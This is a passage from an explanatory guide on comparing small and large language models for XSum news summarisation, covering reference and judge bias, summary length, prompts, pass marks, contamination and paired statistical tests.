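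A Llama model wrote the references, which may also have raised the scores of the two Llama models, the highest in BERTScore. Xu and colleagues' other results allow a rough check. On the same 2024 articles, Llama3.2-3B-Ins led Phi3-Mini by 1.23 points with Llama's references, but switching to Qwen's cut the lead by about two thirds, to 0.43. The paper gives no scores for the 70B models against Qwen's references, so it is unclear whether the 3B Llama would still have beaten Qwen2-72B.

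The consistency figures don't depend on references, and they support the claim that small models can be about as faithful as large ones. But they come from one detector, and the human check included no model above 4B. The study shows that the best small models' summaries were about as similar to Llama2-70B's as those of newer 70B models, with similar rates of detected errors. It didn't test whether readers would find them equally good.

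### Models from 2025 and 2026

Comparisons of small and large models on XSum published in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Recent papers use the dataset mostly to test training or decoding methods on modestly sized models. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), for example, fine-tuned models with 100M and 500M parameters and scored their XSum summaries with ROUGE. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) reported quality and factuality metrics for BART and other models.

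*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) shows how much a score can change without any change to the model. It used a BART-Large fine-tuned on XSum and a method that generates many candidate summaries, then keeps the one most similar to the rest. With 256 candidates and ROUGE-1 as the similarity measure, the final ROUGE-1 score rose by almost 3 points, but BERTScore rose by only 0.7. With BERTScore as the similarity measure, ROUGE-2 fell slightly. A small model that used ROUGE-1 to select its summaries could overtake a larger one on ROUGE-1 with little gain on other graders.

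Newer size comparisons on other texts contain similar reversals. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had models summarise groups of news articles about the same event. They had no reference summaries, so they used ROUGE-L and BERTScore to compare each summary with the articles themselves, and AlignScore, a detector, to check consistency:

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | AlignScore |
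|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 0.165 | 0.582 | 0.398 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.160 | 0.569 | 0.455 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.155 | 0.578 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.146 | 0.532 | 0.429 |

In both families, the 3B model scores highest on similarity to the source and the largest model scores highest on consistency. The ROUGE-L gaps are tiny, and similarity is a doubtful measure of quality because a summary should leave out most of the source. The consistency scores are more relevant, but they don't rise steadily with size either. Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.473, higher than the 72B version.

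In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, a 7B Mistral model beat a 12B Gemma model and GPT-4o on BERTScore. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on German public-sector tasks, including summarisation, and concluded that size alone was a poor predictor of quality. Liu and colleagues compared only leading models and found that the models' order changed between datasets, whether humans or judge models rated the summaries. A ranking on legal texts or meetings may therefore not hold for BBC news.

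The conflict between fine-tuned and prompted models has also outlived GPT-3. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on turning lists of facts from a database into sentences. Reference-based metrics mostly ranked a fine-tuned T5 first, while two judge models put the prompted models ahead. People then checked 110 outputs each from T5-Large and the far larger Nemotron-3-Ultra for faithfulness:

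| Outputs out of 110 | Fine-tuned T5-Large | Prompted Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful according to people | 14 | 9 |
| Unfaithful according to one judge | 21 | 6 |
| Unfaithful according to the other judge | 14 | 2 |
| People's errors that each judge caught | 11 and 11 | 1 and 0 |

Both judges correctly ranked Nemotron above T5, but they exaggerated its lead. People found five more unfaithful outputs from T5 than from Nemotron, whereas the judges found 15 and 12 more. Both judges caught most of T5's errors and almost none of Nemotron's, perhaps because the larger model's errors were harder to spot. If judges do the same on XSum, they will make a small fine-tuned model look worse relative to a large prompted one than it is.

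Changing only the judge can also remove a lead. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study with 30 questions that the supplied text only partly answered, compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with a Llama model. When a Haiku model judged the answers, Claude Haiku was ahead by 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.19. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, Claude Haiku was behind by 0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.08. The stronger judge found many more unsupported claims in both models' answers, and the increase was larger for Haiku's. The Haiku judge may have favoured its own answers, but the two models also write differently, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

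## Set up a fair comparison between small and large models

Even with a sound grader, two models can get different scores for reasons unrelated to their size. One may write longer summaries or perform better with a particular prompt. The researcher may also have chosen a pass mark that favours one of them, or tested them on too few articles to tell them apart.

### Match the lengths

Suppose the reference summary has 20 words. A small model writes 20 words and shares eight of them with the reference, while a large model writes 50 words and shares 12:

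small model: F1 = 2 × 8 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.40

large model: F1 = 2 × 12 ÷ (50 + 20) = 0.34

The large model's summary has higher recall than the small model's (0.60 against 0.40), so it would rank first on recall alone. But 38 of its words don't match the reference, which lowers its precision to 0.24. It would need 14 shared words to match the small model's overall score.

Xu and colleagues asked every model to summarize BBC articles from 2024 in two sentences. The tuned Qwen2 models averaged 41 words at 1.5B, 59 at 7B and 86 at 72B, but length doesn't always grow with size. The 3B and 70B Llama models averaged 70 and 71 words. Padding can probably lower BERTScore's precision, which averages over every word in the summary, although Xu and colleagues describe BERTScore as insensitive to length.

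*Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) measured how length affects ROUGE in headline writing, using a program that only copies the opening words of the text. The program's F1 score peaked at about 18 words, where it was 4.2 ROUGE-1 points higher than at the usual eight words. The paper recommends reporting each model's average length and comparing only models with similar lengths.

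Length can sway human raters too. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) found that the preferences people had regardless of the article strongly favoured longer summaries. But length doesn't always matter. Goyal and colleagues checked whether readers preferred GPT-3's summaries because they were longer. On the BBC articles, the correlation between GPT-3's extra length and its extra votes was only 0.02, so length is a poor explanation for readers' preference there.

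The simplest way to match summary lengths is to ask for a number of words instead of a number of sentences, then count the words in the output. Zhang and colleagues found that the tuned 175B GPT-3 consistently exceeded its limit, so they asked for 25 words and got an average of 52. Researchers can adjust the limit for each model in the same way, using articles outside the test, until the average lengths match. The prompts then differ by one number, which seems less unfair than comparing summaries when one is twice as long as the other.

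If the lengths still differ, a penalty can compensate. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues had people split each reference into single facts and count the share f that a summary contained. For a summary of s words and a reference of r words, they then calculated:

adjusted score = f × e^(min(0, (1 − s/r)/α))

Summaries no longer than the reference keep their full score. The constant α sets how harsh the penalty is, and the researchers chose it so that scores no longer rose with length. With an α of 5, for example, a 50-word summary containing four of the five facts in a 20-word reference would drop from 0.80 to 0.59, while a 20-word summary with three of those facts would stay at 0.60.

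### Would shorter answers help the large model?

Hakim found evidence that long answers can hide a large model's ability. He retested four large and three small models on the 115 questions where small models had done better, this time telling them to be brief, for example by setting a limit of 50 words for a mathematics problem. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

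Part of that gain may come from how Hakim selected the questions. If two equally good models each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, only the first model will be right on about 160 of them. A researcher who kept just those 160 would see a gap of 100 points. If a new prompt then reshuffled each model's mistakes, the second model would seem to improve from 0% to about 80%. Hakim's selection creates a milder version of this problem, because he chose questions on which the large models did poorly. A random sample would avoid it.

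Hakim calls the narrowing of the gap an upper bound because the large models in this experiment were especially prone to long answers. Two of them, with 32B and 67B parameters, were also below the study's threshold for a large model.

All five of Hakim's datasets have fixed answers, and XSum isn't among them. The closest to XSum is BoolQ, which gives the model a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it. Asking for brevity slightly widened the large models' deficit there, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that these questions require combining information from several sentences, so cutting the answer short does harm. Summarising an article requires the same skill, and XSum's one-sentence limit already leaves little room for rambling. His result is a good reason to try a prompt that asks for brevity on XSum, but not to expect a gain of 26 points.

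### Test more than one prompt

Adding five XSum examples to the prompt lowers the tuned 175B GPT-3's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77, which is below the 0.81 that the tuned 350M model scores without examples. Comparing 0.77 with 0.81 would suggest that the small model is more faithful, but when both models get the same prompt, the large model leads by 0.16 without examples and by 0.14 with them.

The choice of examples can also matter. Zhang and colleagues used short articles of 50 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that five would fit in the prompt, and picked the XSum ones by hand because random selection sometimes produced unreadable text. Five other examples might have contained fewer unsupported facts and done less damage. Researchers who use examples should check each reference summary against its article, then try several sets.

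Identical prompts aren't always neutral either. Xu and colleagues tried three prompts on their 2024 BBC articles: a plain request for two sentences, the same request preceded by a line telling the model it was a helpful summary assistant, and a request with a list of four requirements.

| Model | BERTScore with the plain / assistant / detailed prompt | Marked consistent (%) with the same prompts |
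|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B-Ins | 68.64 / 60.31 / 62.46 | 89.6 / 89.8 / 78.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Ins | 74.95 / 74.94 / 75.12 | 95.6 / 96.2 / 94.6 |

The changes hardly affected the Llama model. But the extra line about being an assistant more than doubled its BERTScore lead over the 0.5B model, from 6.3 to 14.6 points. That line also increased the 0.5B model's average summary length from 65 words to 150, so length may again explain part of that model's drop in score.

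A fair procedure is to give every model the same few prompts and report all the results. To compare the models at their best, the researcher can choose a prompt for each one using separate validation articles. Choosing prompts on the test articles would favor whichever model was tried with the most prompts.

### Report more than one pass mark

Some studies count a summary as correct if its score is above a pass mark. For example, a small model S and a large model L might each summarise five articles. S scores 0.31 every time, and L scores 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27.

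| Measure | S | L |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Summaries above 0.30 | 5 | 2 |
| Summaries above 0.40 | 0 | 2 |

L has the higher mean score, but at a pass mark of 0.30, five of S's summaries pass and only two of L's do, because three of L's just miss it. At 0.40, two of L's summaries pass and none of S's do. A researcher who published only one pass rate could therefore make either model look better without changing any summary or score.

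A similar effect lies behind a dispute about whether language models suddenly gain abilities as they grow. Researchers call an ability emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random after it (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their reasoning, a model's chance of being right can rise smoothly with size while an all-or-nothing score seems to jump.

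Under a strict faithfulness rule on XSum, a summary passes only if every detail is right. If a model gets each detail right with probability p, independently of the others, a summary with four details passes with probability p⁴. The last column shows a summary with ten details.

| Details right (%) | Summaries passed, four details (%) | Summaries passed, ten details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13 | 1 |
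| 70 | 24 | 3 |
| 80 | 41 | 11 |
| 90 | 66 | 35 |

If each row were a larger model than the one above it, accuracy on details would rise by ten points with each row, while the pass rate for ten details would stay near zero and then rise sharply.

The scoring method doesn't explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability a model gave the correct answer. The improvement still began abruptly once the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. This evidence doesn't come from summaries, so a sudden improvement on XSum could come from the scoring method or from a real change in the model's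 ability.

An all-or-nothing rule can still be the right one. A news service that can't publish a sentence with a single wrong name needs to know how many sentences are entirely right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues didn't object to such scores in themselves. The precaution is to fix the pass mark before scoring the models, and to publish the pass rate with the mean score and the pass rates at a few other marks.

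### Use articles newer than the models

XSum's articles are old enough that a model's web training data may include them in full, with the opening sentences that became the references. A model that has memorised an article can reproduce the BBC's wording and get a high ROUGE score without summarising anything. Memorisation could also lower its faithfulness score, because the model may add a year or a first name that is missing from the source article.

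If test items appear in the training data, the resulting gain in scores can look like an effect of size, because larger models remember more. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that memorisation grows with model size and with how often a text appears in the training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that test data in the training set inflated translation scores, and that larger models were more sensitive to it. It also describes experiments in which altered copies of test items helped nearly as much as exact ones, so removing only exact copies from the training data may not be enough.

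To guard against memorisation, Goyal and colleagues ran their reader study on BBC articles from 2022, and Xu and colleagues added some from 2024. Goyal and colleagues informally saw no obvious difference in GPT-3's performance on older articles. In Xu and colleagues' results, each of the two best small models had a BERTScore on the 2024 articles within about a point of its score on XSum. That is weak evidence against memorisation, because the reference summaries came from large models, so remembering the BBC's sentence would have helped little.

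A model trained in 2026 may have seen both collections, so the test articles need to be later than the training data of every model in the comparison. Researchers can keep the XSum format by removing the opening sentence from each new article. They can then compare the large model's lead over the small model on the old and new articles. If the lead falls from six points to two, memorisation is a likely reason, although the new stories might also suit the small model. Comparing leads is safer than comparing scores, because harder articles would lower both models' scores.

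*Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) tests directly for contamination in datasets including XSum's test set. One of its methods counts how often a model reproduces test items exactly or almost exactly. On XSum, an exact copy of the BBC's opening sentence would be especially suspicious if it included a fact that the source article lacks.

### Decide how many articles to test

With five examples in the prompt, the tuned 6.7B GPT-3 beat the 175B model on faithfulness by 0.85 to 0.77. Both scores come from 100 articles, and another 100 would have given somewhat different ones. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from sample to sample. For yes-or-no verdicts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as:

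standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of summaries that pass and n is the number of articles. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

100 articles: √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) = 0.055

500 articles: √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 500 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 500) = 0.025

The gap of 0.08 is therefore about 1.4 standard errors with 100 articles and 3.2 with 500. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if the two models were equally good. The small model's lead could easily be luck with only 100 articles.

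Three raters judged each summary, and raters who read the same summary tend to agree, so their votes carry less information than votes on 300 different summaries would. Treating the 300 votes as independent would raise the figure from 1.4 to 2.5 and make the lead look significant. The correct figure for independent samples is between 1.4 and 2.5. Miller recommends averaging the scores within each article or using a formula for clustered data. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

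Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error is 50% too small, a gap reported as 3.2 standard errors is really 1.6.

### Compare the models article by article

Small and large models usually summarise the same articles, and some articles are hard for both. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each article removes much of that shared difficulty. Suppose the 100 verdicts in the example came out like this:

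| | Large model faithful | Large model unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Small model faithful | 75 | 10 |
| Small model unfaithful | 2 | 13 |

The totals are still 85 and 77, but the models differ on only 12 articles, and the small model wins 10 of them. The standard error of the average difference falls from 0.055 to 0.034, so the gap is now 2.4 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it gives a more precise answer from the same data.

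Paired resampling, also called the paired bootstrap, gets a similar answer without a formula:

1. Draw 100 articles at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep both models' scores for every article drawn, and calculate the gap between their averages.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the gaps.
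4. Take the middle 95% as the interval. If it excludes zero, the gap is significant at the usual level.

In this example, the interval would run from roughly 1 to 15 points in the small model's favour. Drawing the articles separately for each model would lose the advantage of pairing. Goyal and colleagues used this test for their reader study and found that GPT-3's lead on BBC articles was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average, where the formula works just as well, but it is useful for more complicated scores.

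Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To detect a true gap 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the difference on one article) ÷ gap²

Detecting the gap of 0.08 requires about 370 articles if the samples are independent, or about 140 with the paired results in the table. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would require roughly 1,000 articles even with pairing, if the models still disagreed on 12% of them.

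Two studies seem to disagree about whether so many articles are necessary. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, compared FlanT5-XXL and StableLM on XSum and two other news datasets. Under ROUGE-1 and under BERTScore, the higher-scoring model was the same with 25 to 50 articles as with about 10,000. People also ranked summaries by these two models and GPT-4 for 100 articles per dataset, and their overall preferences stayed the same in random subsets of 50. But Liu, Fabbri and colleagues estimated that when two models are one or two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall on CNN/Daily Mail, human evaluation would detect the difference only about 20% of the time with 100 articles and 50% with 500.

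The size of the quality gap between the models explains much of the conflict. Fifty articles can be enough when one model is clearly better, but not when a 3B model is nearly as good as a 70B one. Shaib and colleagues also drew their subsets from the same 100 human-rated articles, so their test couldn't show whether another 100 would have produced a different winner. They also report that how strongly one model was preferred varied considerably between subsets, even when the preferred model stayed the same.

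Comparing many models can also produce significant differences by chance. If all 17 of Zhang and colleagues' set-ups were equally good, about seven of the 136 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 exam questions and concluded that claims about which model is better need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With six models and 15 pairs, a gap would be significant only if its p-value was below 0.0033.

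When new articles are scarce, generating several summaries per article can help. A model that picks its words partly at random will write a different sentence each time, and averaging the scores removes some of the resulting noise. In Miller's example, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more could never cut it by more than two thirds. He advises against making the model less random just to get a steadier score, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

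### What to report

A published comparison should include:

- the exact version and size of each model, and whether it had instruction tuning or fine-tuning on XSum
- the number and dates of the articles, how the researchers chose them, and when each model's training data ends
- the full text of every prompt, any examples in it, and the settings for choosing words
- the average number of words in each model's summaries
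- the grader's version and settings, the source of any references, and the grader's error rate for each model on human-labelled summaries
- separate scores for faithfulness and relevance, with the mean and the pass rates at several marks
- the paired difference between models, its 95% interval, and the number of pairs compared
- every summary and its score, so that other researchers can apply a different grader
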